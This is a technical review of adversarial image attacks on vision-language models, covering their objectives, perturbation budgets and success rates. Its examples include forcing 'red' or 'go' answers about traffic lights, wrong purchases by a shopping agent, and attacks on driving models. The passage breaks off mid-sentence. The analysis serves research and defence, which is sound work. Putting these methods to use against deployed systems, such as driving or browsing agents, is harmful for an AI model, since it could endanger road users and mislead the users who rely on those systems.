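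This barrier is specific to classifiers trained on short answers. Little in their training would lead them to give "partly" a high score after a question about animals. A vision-language model writes its answer token by token and has learned from a much wider range of text, so the 7.8% and 4.6% are a poor guide to how well it would resist such an attack.

### Predicting which answers are easy

The language prior should also show in a model's ordinary answers. Xu and colleagues asked both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 unaltered photographs and counted how often each answer came up. They did not select the photographs for sport, so the counts partly show which answers the question itself makes likely. They then attacked a single photograph repeatedly, with a different target answer each time.

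The attack could force every answer that a model had given at least once, with a probability above 10%. More frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities, though the researchers call the match loose and give no correlation coefficient. Their plots leave out answers that never came up, so the test supports the claim that frequent answers are easy targets, but not the claim that answers a model never gives are hard ones. The test used only one question and one starting photograph.

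N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, and many of MCB's answers had nothing to do with sport. Xu and colleagues think that N2NMN filters out irrelevant answers because it assembles its network from the question. This would leave the attacker with fewer targets. The counting step needs no gradients, so anyone who can send a model ordinary photographs can estimate which false answers will be easy to force.

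The prior can also involve the picture. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) searched a later version of the VQA dataset for simple rules that predict the answer. In the 667 training examples where the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. An attacker who wants "tennis" may therefore need to produce only the features of a racket, not those of a whole match.

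### Why "red" is an easy target

*Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* reports that "red" is among the most frequent answers to "what color" questions, along with white, blue and black. *Don't Just Assume Look and Answer* shows white, red, blue, green and yellow as the leading training answers to questions that begin "what color is the". Xu and colleagues give no separate count for traffic lights, but "red" is very unlikely to be a rare answer for them, since it is one of the three colours a traffic light normally shows. The language prior therefore gives almost no protection against an attack that targets "red". It would probably block "seven" and might make "purple" harder to force.

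"Green" fits the question just as well, so an attacker could probably make the model answer "green" about a red light with little trouble. That is the more dangerous mistake, though Xu and colleagues did not show it. The prior mostly blocks answers that a person or a simple check would reject anyway.

Training on more balanced data could weaken the barrier. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced a dataset in which each question comes with two similar pictures that have different answers. This raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, by 56% on average. A model trained on such data has to rely more on the picture, as its developers intend, but the attacker controls the picture. Xu and colleagues used the original dataset, so their results do not show how large this effect would be.

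Researchers can use the method from *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) to measure how much a colour prior matters in a current VLM. The study uses line drawings of objects that have a typical colour, fills between 0% and 100% of the object with that colour or an unusual one, and asks what colour the object is. The same test with drawings of traffic lights would show how much of the drawing has to be red before a model answers "red".

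### Why attention and modules gave little protection

In the stop-sign example, both models' attention moved to a street sign when the answer changed from "stop" to "one way". When the attack turned "train" into "bus", attention moved from the rail tracks to the windows, which look like those of a bus. The attention maps show that attention and the answer changed together, but they do not prove that the shift in attention caused the false answer. Researchers could test this by keeping the attention weights from the original photograph and running the rest of the model on the altered one. If the answer was still "one way", the shift in attention would not have been necessary.

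In the attack on DenseCap, the boxes stayed on the right objects while the captions became false. This suggests that a model can locate an object correctly and still describe it wrongly.

Attention offers little protection because it is differentiable. Xu and colleagues' objective contains no term for attention, but the attack can still manipulate it because backpropagation runs through the attention weights as it does through every other layer. The attack can therefore raise the target's logit both by changing a region's features and by changing how much that region counts.

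N2NMN's modules gave no clear advantage either. Averaged over the five photographs, the attack succeeded in 95.3% of attempts on N2NMN and 94.9% on MCB. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call N2NMN slightly more robust, because the target answers reached lower probabilities on it and it resisted more answers of the wrong type. Neither difference would help a user who asks a sensible question and sees only the final answer.

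### Transfer between the two models

Many adversarial images made for one model also worked on the other. With the 100 hand-picked targets, 79 images transferred from MCB to N2NMN and 60 from N2NMN to MCB. These are high figures for a targeted attack. Earlier work on image classifiers, which Xu and colleagues cite, had found that almost no targeted adversarial images transferred between models.

Xu and colleagues attribute the high figures to the ResNet-152 image encoder that the two models share. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not control for it. Retraining one of the models with a different image encoder and repeating the test would show how much of the transfer depends on the shared encoder.

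The shared encoder also limits what the result shows about black-box attacks, because an attacker who has the target model's image encoder already knows a large part of that model, even without the layers that combine image and question.

Xu and colleagues do not explain why transfer worked better from MCB to N2NMN than the reverse. With 100 images each way, the gap of 19 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the images made for MCB had higher target probabilities, so they could lose more of their effect when transferred to another model and still succeed.

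### An attack that accepts any wrong answer

*Attend and Attack* tested an untargeted attack on a VQA model called Show, Ask, Attend and Answer. It trained a second network to produce the change to each image from the features that the VQA model attends to, instead of optimising each image separately. The attack lowered the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 33.4%. Accuracy fell most on questions about colour, from 62.3% to 12.8%, and barely changed on questions about number, from 31.7% to 30.9%. The colour result fits the ease of the traffic-light attack, but it does not show how often an attacker could have obtained "red" in particular.

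The paper reports noise of 0.0048 for its own attack, but it defines noise as the mean squared change, so the images changed more than that figure suggests. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.0048 corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.069, or 17.7 on the 0–255 scale, which is close to Xu and colleagues' limit of 20.

The paper's comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack is also doubtful. That attack lowered accuracy only to 48.9%, with reported noise of almost 0.2, which is an RMSE of about 114 by the same definition. Xu and colleagues used a version of the same attack on other models, with far smaller changes, and it forced chosen answers in more than nine out of ten attempts on the 30,000 combinations. *Attend and Attack* probably used a weak version, so its results are better evidence that colour answers are fragile than that attention makes an attack stronger.

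## A 2026 demonstration: a red light answered with go

The 2017 traffic-light attack made the model answer "red" about a green light, which is the less dangerous of the two possible mistakes. In January 2026 the chip company NVIDIA published an attack that produced the more dangerous one. In *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, NVIDIA security researcher Joseph Lucas altered an image of a red traffic light and asked a VLM "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop" for the original image and "go" for the altered one.

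The post is a tutorial for software developers. It describes one company's demonstration on one image, with one question and one model, and gives no success rate. It is useful for the logits it prints during the attack, which show how a method for classifiers can be applied to a model that generates text.

Lucas assumes that the attacker has the complete model and knows the question word for word, but can change only the image. Getting the model, PaliGemma 2, is easy because anyone can download its weights. Knowing the exact question is realistic for an application that always asks the same one.

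### From the picture to the next token

PaliGemma 2 joins an image encoder, SigLIP, to a language model, Gemma 2. Lucas used a version with 3 billion parameters that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. According to *PaliGemma 2* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, SigLIP works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of this size therefore has 16 rows of 16 patches, which the encoder turns into 256 vectors. A linear projection (multiplication by a matrix of trained numbers) maps these vectors into Gemma 2's token space, and the results go in front of the question.

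The question can also affect how the model represents the picture. *PaliGemma 2* upgraded the first version of the model with a newer language model. In that first version, the image and question positions can all attend to one another, as *PaliGemma* (2024) explains, so the vector for a patch that shows the red lamp may differ between "should I stop or go?" and "how many cars are there?" This doesn't hinder an attacker who knows the question.

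PaliGemma resizes every image to a fixed square size, so an attacker who wants to alter a larger photograph has to include the resizing in the gradient calculation. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) did this for other VLMs in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* by rewriting each model's image preparation as a differentiable function.

Lucas used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. For the first token of the answer, the VLM therefore works like a classifier with one class per token. "Stop" and "go" are each a single token, so the attacker only has to make the model choose "go" instead of "stop" as its first token.

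### The logits during the attack

Writing z for a logit, the loss that Lucas minimises is

L(x) = z(stop) − z(go)

This is the logit margin, to which the first two parts of the 2017 objective also reduce, apart from a constant. The loss has no term for distance, because Lucas uses PGD, which limits the change by projection. The attack ran for 20 steps, and the post prints the logits after every fourth step:

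| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 | 3.7 to 1 for "stop" |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 | 66 to 1 for "go" |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 | 730 to 1 for "go" |
| 16 | 5.938 | 13.750 | 2,500 to 1 for "go" |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 | 3,400 to 1 for "go" |

The odds are the exponential of the margin. At step 4, "stop" leads by 1.31, which gives odds of about 3.7 to 1. At step 20, "go" leads by 8.125, which gives odds of about 3,400 to 1. The model's number format rounds logits between 8 and 16 to the nearest sixteenth, so the 3,400 could be off by about 5%.

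"Go" overtook "stop" between steps 4 and 8. With greedy decoding, the later steps made no difference to the answer. They would matter if the model sampled its answers, because at step 8 it would still give "stop" about once for every 66 times it gave "go". The margin moved by 5.5 between steps 4 and 8 but by only 0.3 between steps 16 and 20, perhaps because many pixel values had reached the edge of the permitted range by then. The post doesn't include logits for the unaltered image, so the initial lead of "stop" is unknown.

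The odds compare only two tokens, so they don't show how probable "go" became. If a third token had a logit of 14 at step 20, the model would have given that answer instead. A news report, *NVIDIA Research Exposes Critical VLM Security Flaws in AI Vision Systems* (Hisokawa, 2026), says the model answered "go" with high certainty, but the printed logits are not enough to establish that.

The loss has the same weakness, because an attack could lower it a long way by pushing "stop" down and still leave some third token with a higher logit than "go". Between steps 4 and 20, the logit of "stop" fell by 7.6, while that of "go" rose by only 1.9. The 2017 attack avoids this weakness by finding the strongest rival again at every step. The simpler loss was enough here, probably because the question names "stop" and "go" as the two possible answers.

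### How much did the image change?

NVIDIA gives no perturbation budget or measure of distance. It writes that it didn't take much perturbation for "go" to overtake "stop", and that PGD generally keeps changes small. Hisokawa calls the changes invisible to human eyes, but NVIDIA does not claim this about the image.

The number of steps isn't enough to determine how much the image changed either. If each step moves a pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, 20 steps can move it by at most 20. With steps of 5, the limit would be 100, unless the projection set a lower one. The demonstration therefore can't show how small a change is enough to turn "stop" into "go".

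The demonstration also cannot show how often the attack works, because a method that succeeded on only one image in twenty would still produce an example for a tutorial.

### An answer that did not fit the question

Lucas then ran the same attack with "eject" as the target, and the model gave that answer. This is more surprising than "go" because the question offers "go" as a possible answer. In the 2017 experiment, attacks whose target was the wrong type of answer for the question succeeded only 7.8% of the time on one model and 4.6% on the other.

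A difference in training could explain why the attack worked on the VLM, though NVIDIA's example does not test this. Some answers, such as "partly" to a question about an animal, may have been impossible to force from the 2017 classifiers because they had learned only from short answers to suitable questions. Gemma 2 learned from general text, in which "eject" is sometimes the right next word.

One example also isn't enough to show that the language prior no longer protects a VLM. "Eject" is a command, like "stop" and "go", so it is closer to an expected answer than "partly" is to the name of an animal. NVIDIA doesn't report logits for this run, so it isn't clear whether "eject" needed more steps than "go" or a larger change to the image. Researchers could find out by attacking the same images with "go", "yellow" and "eject" as target answers and recording the smallest budget at which each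 one succeeds.

For a driving system, "go" is still the more dangerous answer, because a program that accepts only "stop" or "go" would discard "eject".

### Forcing whole sentences

Larger tests have used targets that fit the question even less, most of them longer than one word. To force a sentence of K tokens, y₁ to y_K, the attacker usually minimises

L(x) = −Σₖ log P(yₖ | x, Q, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Each term is the loss on one target token, given the image x, the question Q and the target tokens before it. The attacker supplies those earlier tokens rather than having the model generate them, which is called teacher forcing and gives all K terms in one pass through the network. This is sound under greedy decoding because, if y₁ has the highest logit, the model outputs it and then predicts the second token from the same input that the second term uses. The same reasoning applies to each later token.

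The attack can still fail when the total loss is low. If the three tokens of the target "It is green" have probabilities of 90%, 95% and 40%, the loss is 1.07, but the model may end with "red" if that word has 50%. If all three have 65%, the loss is higher, at 1.29, yet the model gives the whole target. One weak token is enough to change the answer, which helps explain why long targets are harder.

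Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, used this objective on four open VLMs. They combined 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target sentences for 500 attempts per model. One target was the full name of an academic conference, in reply to a request to describe the image. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompt. The paper gives an average of 90.25%, although the figures in its table average 90.75%. Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL also have identical results for four of the five prompts, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. Neither oddity changes the overall result, because success rates on the other two models were always at least 83%.

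Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, scored their attempts more strictly. They chose five target responses with unrelated meanings and counted a success only if the model's response matched the target character by character. When they asked the question used during the attack and capped pixel changes at 16 on the 0–255 scale, the best attack on each of three VLMs succeeded in 88% to 99% of attempts. One of the five targets was a polite refusal to help, which may be easier than "eject" because VLMs learn to give such refusals.

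These results make it seem less likely that NVIDIA's "eject" was luck. An attacker with full access can usually make these models give an answer that has nothing to do with the question, though the language prior may still make such answers harder to force. In another experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues asked the same four models whether an object was in the picture when it was, and tried to make them deny it. At a cap of only 4, they succeeded for 99% to 100% of 518 images. On unaltered images, the models wrongly denied the object in at most 6.7% of cases. The higher success rate fits the idea that plausible answers are easier to force, but a denial is also shorter than the sentences in the first experiment, and Wang, Wang and colleagues report that the attack gets harder as the target gets longer. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of plausibility from that of length.

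This denial test is the closest of the large tests to the traffic-light case, because the false answer is plausible but contradicts the image. However, its questions are about whether an object is present, not what state the object is in.

### One model, very different success rates

Success rates are much lower in some white-box tests. The figures below come from two papers on attacks against models of the same names and sizes, with the same cap of 16. The target is a fixed sentence in the first three rows and a wrong purchase by a shopping program in the last two.

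| Attack and task | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed sentence | 69.2% | 92.8% | 26.8% |
| VMA, fixed sentence | 98.8% | 94.4% | 85.6% |
| Attention Hijacking, fixed sentence | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
| BIM, shopping | 52.6% | not tested | 6.5% |
| PGD, shopping | 53.8% | not tested | 7.7% |

The first three rows come from Wang, Liu and colleagues. VMA is the attack from Wang, Wang and colleagues' paper. It has the same target as PGD but searches differently. It uses Adam, as the 2017 attack did, and replaces the projection with a smooth formula that keeps every pixel value within the cap, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack does with the hyperbolic tangent.

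On Qwen2.5-VL, this change of search method raised the success rate from 27% to 86%, so someone who had tried only PGD might have concluded that the model was robust. PGD's results also vary between studies. Wang, Wang and colleagues could not make it work on LLaVA at all, while Wang, Liu and colleagues succeeded with it in 69% of their attempts on LLaVA-1.5. Details such as the size and number of steps probably account for much of this difference.

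The shopping figures come from Paredes La Torre (2026), *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*. He built a small online shop and let a VLM operate the browser. The VLM received a command such as "buy a sweater", looked at screenshots and chose what to click. The attacker altered one product's image to make the VLM buy the wrong item. BIM is PGD without the random starting point. Each attack had 630 trials per model.

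The paper defines success as the purchase of the attacker's chosen product. Yet every reported success rate is exactly 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so the rates seem to include other failures too. On unaltered images, LLaVA-1.5 failed in 9.8% of trials and Qwen2.5-VL in 1.7%. Compared with those baselines, PGD lowered the rate of correct purchases by 44 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 6 for Qwen2.5-VL.

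Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen2.5-VL is substantially more robust. It did resist these attacks better, but his results suggest that they were weak. A third attack, which did not use the target models' weights, reached 66.9% on LLaVA-1.5 and 15.5% on Qwen2.5-VL. An attacker with the weights could run that attack too, so the strongest white-box attack must succeed at least as often. The task was also harder in one respect than the traffic-light attack, because the attacker controlled only one product image in a larger screenshot. For both reasons, 7.7% is a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker could force a false answer from Qwen2.5-VL.

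An attacker can also compute gradients through the image encoder alone. This takes much less computation, because the encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters of the four VLMs tested in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026). The paper's attack changed each image so that the encoder's output came closer to its output for a different picture. With 1,000 random pairs of images and caps of about 13 to 51, the models described the second picture in 1.6% to 47% of attempts. Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2% however large the cap was. Causing any wrong description was much easier, and the attack did so at least 93% of the time on every model.

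Zhang and colleagues also moved the model's representation of one picture towards that of another, but they matched the image vectors position by position, at the point where these enter the language model. With a cap of 4, Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" for 79.5% of 469 image pairs when asked whether the second picture's main object was present. Zini and colleagues' success rate on a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL was 9% to 25%, with much larger caps. Their test was harder, though, because it required a matching description rather than a "yes".

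## One altered image against many questions

An image altered for "What color is the traffic light?" may fail when the system asks "Is the light green?" or "May I proceed?", because the target pair contains only the first question. Some of the effect may still carry over, since the model uses the altered image for every question. NVIDIA's attacker knew the exact wording, but an attacker who doesn't needs an image that works across questions.

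Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, measured how much an attack built with one question affects a model's answers to other questions about the same image. They attacked the vision-language model InstructBLIP using 32 photographs with 50 questions each, and counted any wrong answer as a success. The model's score over the questions fell from 78.0 to 57.1 when they used one known question per photograph, and to 42.4 when they used all 50. The single-question attack therefore caused more than half as large a drop as the 50-question attack. This is less useful to a targeted attacker, who needs the other answers to change in a particular way.

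### CroPA: making the questions harder

In *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to alter one image so that a model would output the same text whatever the question. Their usual target was "unknown", which VLMs seldom give as an answer, so a success is unlikely to be a coincidence. They counted a success only if the output matched the target exactly.

The simplest method is to add up the loss over several questions. With δ for the change to the image x, T for the target text and Q₁ to Q_k for the questions, the attacker looks for

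min_δ Σᵢ L(x + δ, Qᵢ, T)

The image may overfit to those k questions and fail on a new one. Using more questions helps, but Luo and colleagues found little improvement beyond ten.

Their own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), makes each question harder instead. A VLM turns every token of a question into a vector, called an embedding, before it does anything else. CroPA adds a change η to these vectors and adjusts it to make the target text less probable, while it adjusts the image to make the same text more probable:

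min_δ max_η L(x + δ, Q + η, T)

The attack repeats these operations:

1. Pick one of the questions at random, along with the change that its vectors have built up so far.
2. Take one PGD step on the image to lower the loss.
3. After every N image steps, compute the gradient with respect to the question's vectors and move them one step in the direction that raises the loss.

At the end, the attacker throws η away and keeps the image. The user's question goes to the model as typed. (The printed algorithm computes both gradients with the unchanged question, which would leave η with no effect on the image. The formula and the surrounding text both include η, so this is probably a slip in notation.)

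To see what the altered questions looked like, Luo and colleagues replaced each altered vector with the nearest token in the model's vocabulary, and got the original word back every time. The altered questions therefore lie between the ones people can type, so adding more typed questions would never include them. An image that still makes the model answer "unknown" to them should have some margin for ordinary changes of wording.

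Luo and colleagues tested CroPA on OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives success rates for two of these models when the target answer was "unknown". General questions, such as "Are flags present in the image?", can be asked about any photograph, while specific questions are about the particular photograph being shown.

| Questions used in the attack | Method | OpenFlamingo, general | OpenFlamingo, specific | BLIP-2, general | BLIP-2, specific |
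|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 24% | 39% | 24% | 34% |
| 1 | CroPA | 52% | 69% | 52% | 63% |
| 10 | Sum over questions | 67% | 86% | 68% | 81% |
| 10 | CroPA | 92% | 98% | 86% | 90% |
| 100 | Sum over questions | 70% | 85% | 67% | 76% |
| 100 | CroPA | 96% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

CroPA did better with ten questions than the simple sum did with a hundred. The models are several generations old, so the success rates are not a forecast for current VLMs. The rates also depend on the budget. On OpenFlamingo, halving the budget to 8 reduced CroPA's success rate to 53% on general questions and 75% on specific ones.

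Most of these questions differ in subject, whereas a traffic-light system is more likely to vary the wording of one request. The closest test used only prompts for a short label, such as "What category best describes this image?" With ten of these prompts, CroPA's success rate was only 70% on OpenFlamingo and 82% on BLIP-2. An attack therefore doesn't necessarily work better across changes of wording than across changes of subject, though "unknown" may be harder to force as a label than as an answer.

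The attack's success also depended on the target text. On OpenFlamingo's general questions, it succeeded 96% of the time with "metaphor", 88% with "not sure" and 58% with "I cannot answer". Luo and colleagues conclude that neither the meaning of the text nor its length explains the differences. "I need a new phone" is longer than "I cannot answer" but had a success rate of 83%, which supports their conclusion about length. A handful of texts is too few to settle much about meaning.

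CroPA's main limitation for a traffic light is that it forces the same text for every question. "Red" is a sensible false answer to the question about colour but a useless one to "May I proceed?" *Attention Hijacking* has the same limitation, because Wang, Liu and colleagues also want the model to give one response to many different questions. The sum over questions could include a different target answer for each, such as "red" for the colour, "no" for "Is the light green?" and "no" for "May I proceed?", but Luo and colleagues did not test this. The attacker would have to foresee the questions and write a suitable false answer to each, and the image would have to produce all of those answers within one budget.

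### What the reproduction confirmed

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the main tests on OpenFlamingo with the original code. With the target "unknown", CroPA succeeded on 96.8% of general questions and 98.8% of specific ones, slightly more often than in the original paper. It also kept its overall lead over the simple sum with other target texts, with different numbers of questions, and when the model saw two extra example images before answering. The average success rate rose with the number of steps, as Luo and colleagues had reported, but the rates for individual tasks went up and down.

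The attack required a lot of computation. Fifty images took more than six hours, or about seven minutes each, on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory.

Mittal and colleagues then tried to improve CroPA by giving it a better starting point. An image generator draws a picture of the target text, and the attacker alters the photograph until the image encoder's output for it approaches the output for the drawing. CroPA then starts from the altered photograph. Average success on BLIP-2 rose from 79.6% to 92.1%, but nearly all the gain came from captions and labels. The rate rose from 87.2% to 91.5% on general questions and fell from 94.6% to 93.4% on specific ones.

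Even these modest figures are uncertain, because the paper lists success rates for CroPA on BLIP-2 that are identical to its OpenFlamingo rates for "unknown" and "I am sorry", which looks like a copying mistake. Across the three other target texts in the same table, the new starting point raised success rates by about five percentage points on general questions and one on specific ones.

A second change raised the attack's success on question answering by more than the first. It adds a term to the loss that compares the encoder's value vectors for the altered image with those for a picture of the target. Value vectors carry the content that each patch passes on in an attention layer. With "bomb" as the target, success on BLIP-2 rose from 81.8% to 94.2% on general questions and from 91.0% to 97.2% on specific ones. Both changes need a picture of the target text, which is easy to make for "bomb",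 but it's not obvious what a picture of "no" would look like.

### QAVA: unrelated questions, any wrong answer

The query-agnostic visual attack (QAVA) does not let the attacker choose the answer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues wanted an image that would make a VLM answer wrongly even when they did not know the question in advance. They designed the attack around a module called the Q-Former, which in InstructBLIP sits between the image encoder and the language model. It takes the image features and the question as input and passes 32 vectors to the language model.

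QAVA draws random questions from a pool of 214,354, without checking whether they suit the photograph. For each question it records the Q-Former's output q for the original photograph and q′ for the altered one. It then changes the pixels to make the mean squared difference between the two as large as possible:

max (1/MN) Σᵢⱼ (qᵢⱼ − q′ᵢⱼ)²

Here M is the number of vectors and N is the length of each. The standard version takes 20 steps of size 2, with the perturbation capped at 8. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the photograph because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the original.

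One of the unrelated questions in the paper's diagrams is "What color is the traffic light?", asked about a picture of a little girl. In the diagram, the model answers "red", presumably because of the language prior, since the picture shows no traffic light. QAVA only requires the question to run through the Q-Former, so the answer doesn't have to make sense.

The table compares attacks on InstructBLIP. The attacks on known questions run through the entire model, language model included.

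| Attack | VQA score | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | – | – |
| One known question | 57.1 | 208 s | 32.6 GB |
| 50 known questions | 42.4 | 7,788 s | 32.6 GB |
| QAVA, ten random questions | 44.9 | 387 s | 6.3 GB |

QAVA did almost as much damage as an attacker who knew all 50 questions, and took a twentieth of the time. On VizWiz, a dataset with one question per photograph, QAVA lowered the score from 33.1 to 10.7, while an attack on the known question lowered it to 10.5.

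The number of random questions makes little difference to QAVA. With one question, it lowered InstructBLIP's score to 45.7, and with 25, to 44.1, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. An attack through the whole model with 25 random questions lowered the score only to 54.5, so most of QAVA's strength on this model comes from where in the model it attacks. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they cannot explain why unrelated questions work. A plausible explanation is that much of the Q-Former's output depends on the photograph whatever the question, so damage done under one question carries over to others. QAVA did not outperform the whole-model attack on every model. On one version of BLIP-2, the whole-model attack lowered the score to 15.3 with 25 random questions, while QAVA lowered it to 19.5 with ten.

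The attack's effect depends heavily on the form of the question. On InstructBLIP, the score for yes-or-no questions fell from 94.3 to 73.8, while the score for open questions, excluding those about number, fell from 67.0 to 22.1. "What color is the traffic light?" would therefore be more vulnerable than "Is the light green?" Guessing explains part of the gap, since a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" is right about half the time.

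QAVA forces a wrong answer but doesn't let the attacker choose which one, because its objective pushes the vectors away from their original values without specifying where they should end up. Given an altered photograph of a green light, the model might answer "red", "yellow" or "white", and all three count as the same failure in the score.

### Replace-then-Perturb: changing one fact

*Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite aim of making a VLM identify one object as another while answering every other question as before. The paper compares its method with an older attack that moves a summary vector for the whole image towards the vector for a text such as "helmet". In one picture, the aim was to make the model identify the number 31 as a safety helmet. The older attack made the model mention the helmet, but also a person's head that was not visible in the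 picture.

Their method specifies the lie as a picture. One example turns a stop sign into a 50 mph speed limit sign:

1. A segmentation model, which marks the region that a text describes, finds the stop sign.
2. An inpainting model fills that region with a 50 mph sign and leaves the rest of the photograph alone.
3. The attack alters the original photograph, within the cap, until the image encoder's patch vectors for it approach those for the edited picture.

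The model under attack never receives the edited picture, which serves only as a target. Writing x* for it and E for the encoder, and leaving out some random rotations, flips and changes of size, the loss is

‖E(x + δ) − E(x*)‖ − 0.3 · ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

The first term draws the altered photograph towards the edited one, and the second pushes it away from the original.

This loss contains neither a question nor an answer, so the attacker doesn't need to know the wording. If the patch vectors matched perfectly, the language model would receive the same input as from the edited picture and answer any question the same way. With a limited budget, the match is only approximate. Zini and colleagues use a similar idea to make a VLM mistake a military tank for an ambulance, but their target is a different picture, so the rest of the scene may change too.

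Jang and colleagues built a test set of 100 photographs with 1,001 questions. The answers to 499 questions should change with the object, and the other 502 should stay the same. Five VLMs supplied reference answers for the original and the edited picture. The attack scored a point when the attacked model's answer was at least as close to the reference for the edited picture as to the one for the original. On LLaVA-1.5, with a cap of 16 and closeness measured by word overlap, the full method scored 76.8% by majority vote, against 60.7% for the older attack. Using the edited picture alone, with the older attack's simple search, scored 62.5%, so most of the gain came from the second term of the loss and the random transformations.

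This score can't show whether the other answers stayed the same. For the 502 questions that should keep their answers, the two references ought to be the same. If they are identical, the attack scores a point whatever the model answers. If they differ only in phrasing, the point depends on the phrasing. The results tables also combine the two groups of questions, so the evidence for coherence is mainly a few illustrated examples.

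A better test would score the two aims separately, as *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) does for black-box attacks. That paper asks two questions about each image, one with a false target answer and one unrelated to it. With a cap of 8, four of the attacks it compared forced the target answer in 38% to 70% of cases across five VLMs. The models answered the unrelated question correctly in 66% to 82% of cases. VLMs also get some questions about unaltered images wrong, so those accuracies would have to be compared with the results for unaltered images to show how much the attacks affected the other answers.

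### Four questions about one light

Suppose a photograph shows a green light and two cars, and an attacker wants the model to say the light is red. The table illustrates what each attack is meant to cause or would probably cause. Its entries are not measurements.

| Question | Original | Attack on the first question only | CroPA with target "red" | QAVA | Replace-then-Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
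| What color is the traffic light? | green | red | red | some other colour | red |
| Is the light green? | yes | perhaps still yes | red | yes or no | no |
| May I proceed? | yes | perhaps still yes | red | yes or no | no |
| How many cars are there? | two | probably two | red | perhaps a wrong number | two |

The attack on the first question can cause the model to output both that the light is red and that it is green. An application that uses only the question about colour would never reveal this contradiction, but a second question could.

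CroPA produces answers that don't make sense for the question, more than answers that contradict one another. "Red" doesn't answer a question about the number of cars, and software that expects "yes" or "no" to "May I proceed?" would discard it. QAVA could produce contradictory answers, such as "yellow" for the colour and "yes" to "Is the light green?" This is quite likely because yes-or-no answers withstand the attack better than open ones.

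Only Replace-then-Perturb aims for four consistent answers, and that still requires the edited picture to be consistent. Many junctions have more than one signal. If the attacker repaints one and a second still shows green, the model may answer "yes" to "May I proceed?" because of the second. Cars visibly driving through the junction could have the same effect.

Coherent answers matter less if the system asks few questions. Suppose a photograph of a red light is altered using CroPA, with "yes" as the target answer. If the attack works, the model answers "yes" to both "Is the light green?" and "May I proceed?", which are the answers an attacker would choose to make the car drive on. It would also answer "yes" to "Is the light red?", but this contradiction appears only if the system asks that question.

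## Attacks on driving models in simulation

The attacks described so far altered one picture at a time. A car approaching a junction takes several pictures a second, each from slightly closer, and the system may word its question differently each time. The harm a false "green" can do also depends on how the car uses the answer.

### The role of VLMs in vehicles

Some VLMs in driving systems only answer questions about the scene or give reasons for a decision. Others pass a recommendation, such as "stop", to a separate planner, and some output the path the car should follow.

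Zhang, Wang and colleagues sort research models along similar lines in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024). Dolphins answers questions about driving videos, LMDrive controls a simulated car, and DriveLM combines both kinds of task. All three are open source. When a model has to produce a path, an extra component converts its output tokens into waypoints, the points the car should pass through, and then into steering, throttle and brake commands (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). An attacker can alter an image to change such a model's waypoints directly, without needing a false answer in words.

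NVIDIA's Alpamayo models can do all of these jobs. Alpamayo 1 combines an 8.2-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2.3-billion-parameter component that produces the path. It outputs both the path and its written reasoning. NVIDIA has published the weights on Hugging Face and says running the model requires a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory. Computing gradients takes more memory than running the model, but many research groups have GPUs with enough.

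Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA (2026) says that it also gives a downstream planner high-level decisions such as "yield" or "stop". The Chinese news site TMTPost reported in August that the licence allows commercial use, and listed visual question answering among the model's outputs (*英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, 2026). A current driving model can therefore be asked "What color is the traffic light?"

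The models used in cars may differ from the public ones. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), developers use Alpamayo models as teachers for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a large one. Lucid, JLR and Uber were showing interest in January, but that does not mean they were using the models on the road. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* also describes smaller, distilled versions for NVIDIA's in-vehicle computers.

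An attacker could therefore realistically have full knowledge of the teacher, but a manufacturer can keep its own smaller student model secret. The attacker would then have to create the image using the teacher and hope that it also fools the student.

### ADvLM: one change for many frames

Zhang and colleagues called their attack ADvLM and presented it as the first designed for driving VLMs. It is a white-box attack that adds the same change δ to every frame of a sequence. Writing v for a frame, t for an instruction and y* for the response the attacker wants, the attacker looks for

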